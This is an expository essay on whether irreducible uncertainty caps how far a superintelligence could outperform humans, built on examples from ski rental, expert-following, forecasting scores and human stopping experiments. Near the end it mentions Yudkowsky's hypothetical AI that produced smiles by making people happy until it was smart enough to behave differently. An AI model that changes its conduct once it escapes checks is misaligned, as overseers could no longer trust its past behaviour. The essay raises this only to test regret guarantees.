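# Does Irreducible Uncertainty Limit How Far a Superintelligence Can Outperform Humans?

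## Deciding without knowing the future

Over a long run of fair coin tosses, a child who always calls heads will be right about half the time, and so will the most capable reasoner imaginable, provided that both must call before the toss and neither may inspect the coin or the hand that throws it. Many decisions resemble this to some degree, because people have to act before anyone can know the facts that settle the outcome. A farmer plants before the weather arrives, and a voter chooses a government years before its decisions play out. Uncertainty of this kind may limit how far a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, could outperform people. How tight the limit is depends on how closely real decisions resemble the coin toss.

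A child and a superintelligence are equally good at predicting a coin toss only while they have the same information. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, had 48 people toss coins 350,757 times and record which side faced up before each toss. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on the side they started from 50.8% of the time. An earlier physical model had predicted about 51%, because a tossed coin wobbles in a way that keeps the starting side up for slightly more of the flight. Someone who sees the starting side and bets on it at even stakes therefore gains, on average, about one and a half cents per euro. It also helps to know who is tossing, since one person got the starting side back in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses. And because a coin in flight obeys ordinary mechanics, an agent that could measure its speed and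 spin just after release could in principle do much better.

### Superintelligence, advantage and headroom

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that is still bound by the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson chose this strong definition because whatever limits such a being also limits anything weaker. For most purposes, it is enough to define a superintelligence as an agent with cognitive ability far beyond any human's that is still subject to physics. The essay argues against Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature, and could analyse them all, would find nothing uncertain.

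An *advantage* is the difference between two agents' results on the same problem. If two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and the first gets 20 wrong and the second gets 15 wrong, the second has an advantage of five. *Headroom* is the difference between human performance and the best possible performance with the given information and actions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates headroom with three games.

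A superintelligence would draw every game of tic-tac-toe against a careful ten-year-old, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. In chess, the best programs have been stronger than the best humans since 1997, and their lead has grown. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), measures that lead by the handicap a program can give away. In the early years, the best humans needed a one-pawn handicap to beat the programs, and they now need about 2.4 pawns. Top human play must therefore fall short of perfect play by at least that much, and possibly by more, since nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

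Each bounce in pinball magnifies small differences in the ball's position, so no player, human or machine, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, puts the limit at 12 bounces, even if the ball's starting position is known to atomic precision. A machine could still beat a human, but it would need faster reactions or shots that keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. Expert players already score most of their points with such shots.

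A superintelligence would have little room to outperform humans at tic-tac-toe, because the game is so easy that people already play it almost perfectly. It would also have little room to outperform them at planning in pinball, which is too hard for anyone, including a superintelligence, to do well.

Some arithmetic shows why an unpredictable task can shrink a lead. Suppose a bent coin lands heads with probability $p = 0.7$, and two forecasters each state a probability $q$ of heads. Score them with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. The expected score is

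$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term is 0.21 for every forecaster, however skilled. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the coin's probability. A human who says 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.01 and scores 0.22 on average. A superintelligence that knows the probability exactly scores 0.21, so it can beat this human by only 0.01. Anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 0.5, so a human need never fall more than 0.04 behind on this coin.

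The same holds for any problem and any measure of loss. Let $L^*$ be the best achievable loss, $L^* + h$ the human's loss and $L^* + s$ the superintelligence's, where neither $h$ nor $s$ can be negative. The superintelligence's advantage is $h - s$, which is at most $h$ and does not depend on $L^*$. So knowing that the unavoidable loss $L^*$ is large is not enough to tell how big the lead could be. We also need to know how far humans are from $L^*$ and whether $L^*$ is the same for both agents.

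### Irreducible and reducible uncertainty

The best achievable score can differ between forecasters. Suppose the bent coin was really two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time, and a dealer picks one at random before each toss. A forecaster who cannot tell the coins apart can do no better than say 0.7 every time, which scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who can tell them apart says 0.9 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second, scoring 0.09 and 0.25, for an average of 0.17. If the superintelligence can tell the coins apart and the human who says 0.6 cannot, the superintelligence's possible advantage rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

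The 0.04 that the more accurate forecaster eliminated came from *reducible*, or epistemic, uncertainty, which more data, better models or more computation would remove. The remaining 0.17 comes from *irreducible*, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which no reasoner could remove with the information obtainable.

Dice are a poor example of irreducible uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information, and counts as random only for models that leave that information out. They contrast it with radioactive decay. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment an atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable. So the label "irreducible" covers both things that nobody could ever predict and things that people can't predict with the tools they have.

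Machine learning researchers disagree about which uncertainty counts as aleatoric, or irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One counts all the uncertainty that remains within a chosen class of models as aleatoric. The other objects that a better class of models might remove some of it. This objection matters a great deal when comparing humans with a superintelligence, because such an agent would have no reason to stick to the models humans use.

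More data does not always help either, even when the uncertainty is reducible. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a construction that can be pictured as a machine with two buttons. Each press of the left button shows the result of a new fair coin toss. The right button always shows the result of a single hidden toss made in advance. The task is to predict what the right button will show, using only records of the left button. A million such records, and any amount of thinking about them, would leave the uncertainty at one bit, but a single press of the right button would remove it.

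Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the kinds of data an agent can acquire. Some reducible uncertainty can be reduced with more of the same data, and some only with data from a new source. Between these cases, progress can be very slow. If one record in a thousand came from the right button, a collector would typically need about a thousand records to learn anything useful. A superintelligence restricted to left-button records has no advantage over a child at this task, but if it is allowed to press the right button, it has the largest possible advantage over anyone who is not.

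### Decisions made one after another

Unlike a forecast of a single toss, most real decisions come in a sequence, and earlier choices constrain later ones. Computer scientists call a task an *online problem* if each decision must be made before the later inputs are known. A standard example is a skier who must choose each morning whether to keep renting skis for 10 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how many days of skiing the winter will allow.

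The *hindsight optimum* is the best result obtainable by someone who knew every event in advance. If the winter has four skiing days, the optimum is to rent each day, at a total cost of 40. If it has thirty, the optimum is to buy on the first morning, at a cost of 100. Skiers can't count on matching the optimum because the right choice on the first morning depends on how many skiing days will follow.

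To find out how badly a rule can go wrong, theorists imagine an *adversary*, an opponent who picks the events that hurt the agent most. If the skier buys at once, the adversary ends the season after one day, and the skier has paid 100 when renting would have cost 10. If the skier never buys, the adversary makes the season endless. A sensible compromise is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. The adversary's most damaging response is then to let the season last at least ten days. The skier pays 90 in rent and 100 for the skis, a total of 190, when the best choice in hindsight would have cost 100.

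The ratio of those two numbers, 1.9, is the rule's *competitive ratio*, which is the largest value, over all input sequences, of the agent's cost divided by the hindsight optimum. With these prices, no rule that fixes its buying day in advance has a lower competitive ratio. This limit applies equally to a superintelligent skier and a human who has learned the rule, so neither has an advantage by this measure. But the measure considers only the worst possible winter, and real winters are not chosen to maximize the skier's costs.

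*Regret* measures performance against a more modest standard. It is an agent's total loss minus the loss of whichever single strategy in a fixed *comparison set* turned out best. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and two neighbours each give their advice. After a hundred days, the person has been wrong 35 times, one neighbour 30 times and the other 40 times. If the comparison set is the two neighbours, the regret is five, because the better neighbour made 30 mistakes. If the set also includes a retired meteorologist who was wrong only 20 times, the regret for the same decisions is 15. Low regret therefore means little unless we know who is in the comparison set. An agent can even have negative regret if it switches cleverly between advisers or notices something that none of them did.

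### Missing information and scarce computation

A faster brain would not make the skier's problem easier, because no calculation can reveal how long the season will last. A limit that comes from missing information and holds even with unlimited computation is an *information-theoretic bound*. The fair coin and Young's left-button records set such bounds too.

Other limits come from scarce computation, and they can look exactly like limits that come from irreducible uncertainty. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such generators to show that the same data can be random for one observer and orderly for another. If the generator is strong, an observer who lacks the seed and has a feasible amount of computing time (technically, time polynomial in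 the seed's length) cannot guess the next digit noticeably better than chance. Yet the string contains hardly any real randomness, because the seed determines every digit. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed, find the one that reproduces the digits so far, and predict the rest. For a seed of 128 binary digits, that means up to $2^{128}$ attempts, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros. No one has proved that strong generators exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that they do.

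Chess is a purer case of scarce computation. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so a program can outplay humans only by better working out what follows from a position. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules alone and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Its improvement came entirely from computation, which would not help anyone predict a fair coin toss. Most practical problems involve both missing information and scarce computation. When humans predict something badly, we can't tell from their record alone whether they lack facts that nobody could obtain or have failed to draw conclusions from facts they already have.

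### The dispute over where humans stand

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence and uncertainty is about how far humans are below the limit that unpredictability sets on performance. None of the writers here denies that such a limit exists. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that events grow less predictable the further ahead one plans, so extra intelligence helps less and less with long-range strategy. Heninger and Johnson hold that chaos sets a low limit on some important skills, including predicting human behaviour. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and place trained humans essentially at the limit in geopolitical forecasting and in persuading people to act against their own interest. In its reply, *AI As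 Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level", and Alexander puts the odds at roughly 70 to 30 that AI forecasters will end up far better than the best people. AI Impacts emphasises chaos but still doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

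## What worst-case bounds prove and what they leave open

Everyone in that dispute agrees that a limit exists, and for some simple problems mathematicians can calculate it exactly. Two of their results look at first like strong evidence that intelligence hardly matters when the future is unknown. One is about a skier deciding whether to rent or buy skis, and the other is about a learner deciding which expert to follow.

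### Renting or buying skis

Buying skis on the tenth day has a competitive ratio of 1.9, and a short calculation shows why no other fixed day does better. Divide the prices by ten, so that rent costs 1 a day and skis cost 10. If the skier plans to buy on day $k$, the adversary ends the season that same evening. The skier has then paid $k-1$ in rent and 10 for the skis, which makes $k+9$, while the hindsight optimum is $k$ or 10, whichever is smaller. For $k \le 10$ the ratio is

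$$\frac{k+9}{k} = 1 + \frac{9}{k},$$

which falls as $k$ grows and reaches 1.9 on day 10. If the skier waits longer than that, the optimum stays at 10 while the skier's cost keeps rising, and the ratio is at least 2. So 1.9 is the limit for every deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. For a general price $B$, the same steps give $2 - 1/B$. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, trace the limiting value of 2 to a 1988 paper by Karlin and colleagues.

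The adversary can do this much damage only by knowing the buying day. Suppose instead that the skier draws the day by lot, and the adversary knows the odds but not the result. On any given day, the skier has already bought and spends nothing, buys and spends 10, or rents and spends 1. If $p_d$ is the probability of buying on day $d$, the expected spending on that day is

$$10\,p_d + \Pr(\text{buying later than day } d).$$

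The skier can choose odds that make this sum the same on each of the first ten days. Each $p_d$ must be 10/9 of the one before, so the chance of buying rises from about 6% on day 1 to about 15% on day 10. Expected spending is then 1.535 a day. The hindsight optimum grows by 1 a day over the same ten days, and neither cost grows afterwards, so the skier expects to pay 1.535 times the optimum however long the season lasts. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the ratio for any price $B$ as $1/(1-(1-1/B)^B)$, which rises towards $e/(e-1) \approx 1.582$ as $B$ grows.

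This guarantee holds only on average over the random choice of when to buy. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) considers a season in which the total rent is half the price of the skis. The randomising skier has a 38% chance of having already bought, and so of paying at least twice the optimum, while a skier who waits until day 10 to buy pays exactly the optimum.

No lottery can guarantee a ratio below 1.535. Suppose the season has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each day. Buying this morning costs 10. Waiting until tomorrow costs 1 in rent plus a nine-in-ten chance of having to pay 10, which also comes to 10. Every rule therefore costs 10 on average, whether the skier buys at once, waits for day 10, rolls dice or never buys, so a superintelligent skier would do no better on average in these winters than anyone else. The hindsight optimum averages $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots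 + 0.9^9 \approx 6.51$, and 10 divided by 6.51 is 1.535. A rule that guaranteed a lower ratio in every season would have to average less than 10 in these winters, which is impossible.

### Following experts through coin tosses

The limit for learning from experts also comes from a world in which all learners do equally well in expectation. There are $N$ experts and $T$ rounds. In each round a learner picks one expert to follow, and then a separate fair coin toss for each expert determines whether that expert's advice was wrong (a loss of 1) or right (a loss of 0). Earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, so the expected loss is ½ per round, or $T/2$ in total, however the learner chooses.

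The best expert in hindsight does better than that. Each expert's total loss has a mean of $T/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$. For large $T$ the totals follow a bell curve, and the chance that a given expert lands more than $x$ standard deviations below the mean is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among $N$ experts, about $N e^{-x^2/2}$ will land that low, and this number drops to one when $x = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. The luckiest expert therefore loses about

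$$\frac{T}{2} - \sqrt{2 \ln N}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2} \;=\; \frac{T}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner is expected to make 5,000 mistakes, and the formula predicts 152 fewer for the best expert. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (2015) explains that the formula is exact only in the limit of very many experts and rounds. For 100 experts, the gap is nearer 125. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, attributes the gap to the benchmark being the best of $N$ runs of coin tosses, while the learner gets only one run.

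So every learner in this world has an expected regret of about 125 mistakes, and on average no learner does better than any other. One will usually finish ahead on a particular run, but only by luck. Seldin also describes a less demanding measure, pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the expert whose *expected* loss is lowest. Every learner here has zero pseudo-regret, because all the experts have the same expected loss.

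People can already come close to this limit. A method from the early 1990s called Hedge gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past losses, then follows an expert chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. Seldin proves that Hedge's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$ for any losses that an adversary fixes in advance. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303 more mistakes than the best expert makes, and a tighter analysis matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Hedge is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, so if worst-case regret were the right measure of ability, a superintelligence would have little left to improve.

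### Prophets and philosophers

But regret and the competitive ratio compare an agent with hindsight, so they don't measure its advantage over another agent. Researchers who study when to stop searching compare algorithms with either a *prophet*, who sees all the future values in advance, or a *philosopher*, who follows the best policy possible without foresight. *Prophet Secretary Against the Online Optimal* (2023) describes the philosopher as an algorithm with the same information as its competitor at every step but infinite computing power, which is almost a definition of a superintelligence that has only the facts everyone else has. Theorists have mostly studied the prophet, however, and *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (2024) calls the philosopher's benchmark natural but understudied, largely because it is technically harder to work with.

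The two comparisons can give very different results for the same problem. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, shown here with concrete numbers. A seller receives three offers, one at a time, and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the market is poor, and each offer has a 99% chance of being worthless and a 1% chance of being worth 100. In the remaining case the market is rich, and each offer has a 99% chance of being worth 100 and a 1% chance of being worth a million.

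A seller who ignores earlier offers when judging the current one can average about 4, by turning down 100 the first time and accepting it the second. If the first offer was worthless, the philosopher knows the market is poor and accepts any later offer of 100. If the first offer was 100, the philosopher holds out for a million, because the small chance of a rich market is now worth the wait. This policy averages about 5, and the prophet averages about 6.

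AmaniHamedani and colleagues extend the example to show that sellers who don't learn from earlier offers can do worse than the philosopher by an arbitrarily large factor. They also study sellers who know that the offers come independently from one of $K$ possible markets but don't know which one. No policy can guarantee much more than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the prophet's reward, and the small excess vanishes as $K$ grows. Yet their algorithm comes within any chosen margin of the philosopher's reward, and for a fixed margin, its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In this problem, then, a superintelligence would have little advantage over a person with a good program and potentially a huge one over a person who ignores the evidence, though neither conclusion follows from the 37% limit alone.

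### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

Each agent's regret is its loss minus the same benchmark, the hindsight optimum, so the difference between two agents' regrets equals the difference between their losses. As with the bent coin, the superintelligence's advantage is at most the human's excess over the best achievable loss. In the world of coin-tossing experts, that excess is zero even though the regret is 125.

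Low regret doesn't prove that the excess is small either, because the experts a person follows with Hedge may all be poor, and a superintelligence could draw on better ones.

The Brier score is not the only measure that splits into an unavoidable part and an avoidable one. Under the *log loss*, a forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what actually happened pays a penalty of $-\log_2 q$, measured in bits. If the true probabilities are $p_i$ and the forecaster states $q_i$, the expected penalty is

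$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster with the same information. The second is the *divergence* of the forecast from the true probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only when the forecast matches them. The difference between two such forecasters' losses is therefore the difference between their divergences.

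Suppose ski seasons last 3 days with probability 0.8 and 30 days with probability 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits, which is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows these probabilities. Someone who thinks the two lengths equally likely has an expected loss of 1 bit, 0.28 more than that forecaster. Someone who gives the long season a probability of only 0.1% has an expected loss of 1.99 bits, 1.27 more than that forecaster. Log loss has no upper limit, so overconfident people can fall very far behind, but anyone can keep the gap down to 0.28 bits by giving each length a probability of 0.5. An agent that could reliably learn each season's length beforehand would have no loss.

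### One winter worked out

In these winters, a rule with a better worst-case guarantee can cost the skier more on average. A skier who plans to buy on day 4 pays 3 in rent if the season is short, and 3 in rent plus 10 for the skis if it is long. The average cost is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 13 = 5.0$. The table gives the same calculation for other rules, along with the highest ratio of cost to the hindsight optimum that an adversary could force.

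| Rule | Average cost | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Buy on day 4 | 5.0 | 3.25 |
| Buy on day 5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Buy on day 7 | 5.6 | 2.29 |
| Buy on day 10 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Draw the day by lot | 6.8 | 1.535 |
| Never buy | 8.4 | no limit |
| Know the length in advance | 4.4 | 1 |

The day-4 rule has a worse guarantee than the day-10 rule because an adversary can end the season on day 4, leaving the skier to pay 13 when renting would have cost 4. Its average cost is lower because seasons of that length never occur here. The lottery has the best guarantee of any rule without foresight, but it costs more on average than waiting for day 10.

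If the season's length is truly random, no one can achieve an average cost below 5.0. Buying in the first three days always costs at least 10. A skier still skiing on day 4 knows the season is long and should buy at once. A superintelligence that knows the probabilities would therefore beat a human who buys immediately by an average of 5.0 per winter, and a human who follows the worst-case rule by 1.2. It would have no advantage over a human who also buys on day 4. If it could learn the season's length in advance, its average cost would drop to 4.4, only 0.6 less than the day-4 buyer's.

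A person can match the superintelligence here without a good forecast, because better probabilities save money only when they change the decision. If the long season has probability $\pi$, buying on day 4 costs $3 + 10\pi$ on average, which beats buying at once whenever $\pi$ is below 0.7. The person who wrongly puts the long season at fifty-fifty scores 0.28 bits worse as a forecaster but still buys on day 4, and so pays no more than the superintelligence.

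Knowing more than the average does help, though. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) shows that a skier who knows only the mean season length can sometimes improve on the 1.58 guarantee. The ratio drops to about 1.35 if the mean is half the price, but the benefit disappears once the mean reaches about 84% of the price. Here the mean is 8.4 days and the price is 10, so by that theorem knowing the mean doesn't improve the guarantee, but knowing the full probabilities cuts the average cost from 6.2 to 5.0.

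People who distrust their probabilities can still use them while limiting the worst case. In Kim and Fan's method, the skier chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and buys on the best day for the forecast, but no earlier than day $\lambda B$ and no later than day $B/\lambda$. However wrong the forecast is, the skier pays at most $1 + 1/\lambda - 1/B$ times the optimum. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the skier buys on day 5, pays 5.2 on average if the forecast is right, and never pays more than 2.9 times the optimum.

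Two agents face the same worst-case limit only if they notice the same things. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) adds one signal that is equally likely to arrive at any moment of the season. The signal's timing is its only information, and an early signal makes a short season more likely. For large prices, this lowers the best possible ratio from 2 to about 1.48 for deterministic rules, and from 1.58 to about 1.44 for randomised ones. A skier who overlooks the signal still faces the higher limits.

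### How close people come to optimal play

In games where researchers can compute the best policy, they can also measure how far people fall short of it. The most studied of these games is the secretary problem. An employer interviews applicants in random order and learns only how each one ranks against those before. The employer must hire or reject each applicant on the spot, and wins only by hiring the best of them all. With 100 applicants, the best policy is to reject the first 37 and then hire the next one who beats everyone so far, which wins 37.1% of the time.

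Seale and Rapoport ran this game in the laboratory for *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks* (1997) and found that people tend to stop searching too early. This mistake can have little effect on the chance of winning. Someone who rejects only the first 25 of 100 applicants wins 35.0% of the time, so a perfect player would win only about two more games in a hundred.

Stopping early may not be a mistake if the employer has more ordinary goals. Bearden (2006), in *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, changes the prize so that the employer earns the hired applicant's actual value, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best policy is then to reject only about the first $\sqrt{n}-1$ of $n$ applicants, or nine out of 100. By Bearden's formula, this earns 0.905 on average, while rejecting 37 earns only 0.80. But the original problem's odd prize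 can't fully explain why people stop early. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* describes two experiments in which the payoff rose with the applicant's quality, and people still stopped too early, apparently because they overrated the early applicants.

The largest of these experiments let people learn what to expect. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, had 6,537 people play 48,336 games online. Each player opened boxes containing different sums of money and tried to stop on the largest sum in any box. The researchers randomly assigned each player to games of 7 or 15 boxes and to one of three distributions of money, and told them nothing about the distribution.

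A player who knows the distribution should accept a box only if it beats every earlier box and exceeds a threshold that drops as the boxes run out. With seven boxes left, the threshold is the 88th percentile, and with two left it is the median. This policy wins 62.2% of 7-box games and 59.9% of 15-box games. A player who doesn't know the distribution can win at most about 41% and 39%.

In their first game, people did clearly worse than even those lower rates, but they matched them by about the second. After a few more games, they came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the full-knowledge optimum. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an idealised player with perfect memory and the correct thresholds in percentile terms, and it needed up to seven games to reach the optimum. A superintelligence would therefore have a large advantage over a beginner but a modest one over someone with a little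 practice. The volunteers were unpaid, so more motivated people might come closer still. The researchers excluded one player who had won 46 of 54 games, because even an optimal player had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so well.

Goldstein and colleagues note that several earlier experiments, including Seale and Rapoport's, found no learning, perhaps because those players saw only ranks or already knew the distribution. People sometimes stop too late rather than too early. In *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* (2021), players could see up to five random numbers between 0 and 150 and had to accept one. The last number is worth 75 on average, so players should accept the fourth if it exceeds 75. Working backwards in the same way gives thresholds of about 94 for the third number, 104 for the second and 111 for the first. People set their thresholds too high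 and so tended to hold out too long. In *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* (2025), 317 people decided when to leave a source of reward that was running down. The best time to leave ranged from 2 to 7.5 seconds depending on the source, and most people stayed too long and lost a substantial part of the reward.

Bandit tasks, named after slot machines, add the problem that players see only the payoff of the option they choose. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020) reports on 31 people who played 300 rounds with four options whose payoffs kept drifting. They picked the best option 21.5% of the time in the first round, 49% after five rounds and about 68% on average. Choosing at random would give 25%. Even a perfect player would score below 100%, because they would sometimes have to try other options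 to find out whether those had improved.

*Building momentum* (2025) compares people with a computer agent optimised for the same task. Players collected tokens of different suits towards a target and could switch suits along the way. In both experiments people earned less than the agent because they tended to stay with the suit they had already made progress in, even when another had better prospects. The gap was especially large when the odds of the suits differed most, such as when one suit had an 80% chance and another 20%.

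## Nature, markets and thinking opponents

How much a superintelligence could gain by being clever depends on whether its environment reacts to it. The boxes, tokens and slot machines in these experiments did not react to the people who played them, but the adversary in the worst-case theorems does.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the two cases as two devils. The Manichaean devil is an opponent set on winning, who bluffs, hides his plan and changes it as soon as anyone begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil is only the absence of order. Wiener thought scientists face the Augustinian devil, because nature may take all our resources to understand but does not change to confuse us again once we have understood it.

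A physicist can make up for years of failed experiments with one success, because nature does not exploit the failures. A chess player who makes one mistake against an alert opponent may lose the game. Wiener concluded that scientists' results depend on their best moments and chess players' results on their worst. If so, a superintelligence could outdo people in science by having better ideas, and at games just by blundering less. Its lead in science might not last, because any law of nature it discovered would work equally well for everyone who learned it.

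### A dispute about randomness

Guarantees for learners who follow experts hold against both devils, and computer scientists and statisticians have long argued about how useful that breadth is. The argument began with a method called weighted majority. Each of $n$ experts starts with a weight of 1 and answers yes or no. The learner gives the answer with more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

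Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, a set of lecture notes, proves in a few lines how badly this can go. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After $M$ mistakes, the total is at most $n(3/4)^M$. An expert who has made $m$ mistakes still has a weight of $(1/2)^m$, which cannot exceed the total. Applied to the best expert, this gives

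$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

A second version keeps the same weights but picks the expert to follow at random, in proportion to weight, as Hedge does. Its expected number of mistakes is at most $1.39m + 2\ln n$. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the first version's bound is 58 mistakes and the second's is 33 expected mistakes. Charikar shows that milder penalties can bring the factor 1.39 arbitrarily close to 1, but the second term then grows.

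No deterministic method for combining experts' predictions can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert makes. Suppose one expert always says yes and the other always says no. An adversary who knows the method can choose each outcome to make its answer wrong. After 100 rounds, the method has made 100 mistakes, while one of the two experts has made at most 50.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, was suspicious of the idea that random choices could improve anything, since they contain no knowledge. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he attributed the randomised learner's better guarantee to the assumption that an adversary can foresee the deterministic learner's answer but not the random draw. The guarantee would no longer hold if the adversary had a copy of the random numbers. Randomness therefore does not make the learner better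 at predicting, and it helps only against an opponent who can predict the learner's answers.

Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version should usually do better in practice, provided some of the experts beat chance, because most environments are not "an adversarial telepath". Suppose 70% of the weight is behind yes, and yes is right 70% of the time. A learner who always says yes is wrong 30% of the time, while one who says yes at random 70% of the time is wrong $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. A commenter who simulated experts with independent errors also found that the randomised version did worse on average, and that both versions did far better than their guarantees.

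Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, agreed in the same comment thread that randomness cannot improve your average result if you know how likely each input is. A randomised method is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of them must do as well as the mixture. But he doubted that people usually know these probabilities.

One version of his example uses a row of a million digits. A quarter of them are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half. For any deterministic search, there is a row that forces it to inspect 250,001 digits before it can determine which half has the ones. Someone who inspects digits at random finds a one after four tries on average, however the row is arranged.

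Yudkowsky answered that once you know your probabilities, you should work from them, and that an environment too orderly to treat as random probably has structure worth exploiting. Aaronson replied that knowing the probabilities is an enormous assumption, because programmers often have only a vague idea what inputs their program will get.

The argument resumed in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's post *Can noise have power?* (2014). One commenter separated three kinds of environment: one that does not react, an adversary who knows your method but not your random numbers, and an adversary who knows both. Randomness helps only against the second in that scheme. Another commenter pointed out that damaging inputs can occur without an adversary. The simplest form of quicksort, a standard way of sorting lists, can be very slow on lists that are already partly sorted, and such lists are common.

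Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, defended worst-case guarantees in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). Suppose you bet on horses after seeing how other people have bet. With a method like Hedge, you can do almost as well over many races as the best of a billion other bettors, no matter how the results are produced. By Hedge's formula, you would lose at most about 644 more bets than that person in 10,000 races. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives a family of such methods, a few of them optimal, using mostly algebra and elementary probability.

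In a second essay, *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt gave cases in which randomness helps without an opponent. Researchers testing a job-training programme assign people to it at random because they don't know which hidden differences between people affect earnings. Programmers also want software that works on any input, because someone may later reuse it with different inputs.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the first essay that when a method of this kind works, there should be a probabilistic explanation. He also asked how it would handle an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became smart enough to behave differently. This is a fair challenge to regret guarantees, which limit the total loss over many rounds but offer little protection in a single round that matters more than all the rest.

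Neither side disputed the theorems. As with the skiers, a strategy that protects against the worst case can do worse on average. In the 70% example, a superintelligence that knew the odds would be wrong 12 percentage points less often than a person who chose at random in proportion to the weights, but no less often than a person who went with the majority.

### Chance is milder than malice

An agent's regret grows much more slowly when events follow fixed odds than when an adversary chooses them, because the agent can learn the odds. In a bandit task with two slot machines, if an adversary sets the payouts, even the best player's expected regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If each machine has fixed odds, regret measured against the better machine need only grow in proportion to $\ln T$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 10 but $\ln T$ by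 only 1.5.

The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no one can do better than logarithmic growth without extra knowledge. Their theorem, in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, covers every rule that does well whatever the odds turn out to be (technically, every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$). For such a rule, regret over a long run is at least about

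$$\ln T \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{D_i},$$

where the sum covers every option except the best. $\Delta_i$ is the average amount lost by playing option $i$ once. $D_i$ is the divergence of its odds from those of the best option, the same quantity that measures a forecaster's avoidable log loss, but with natural logarithms.

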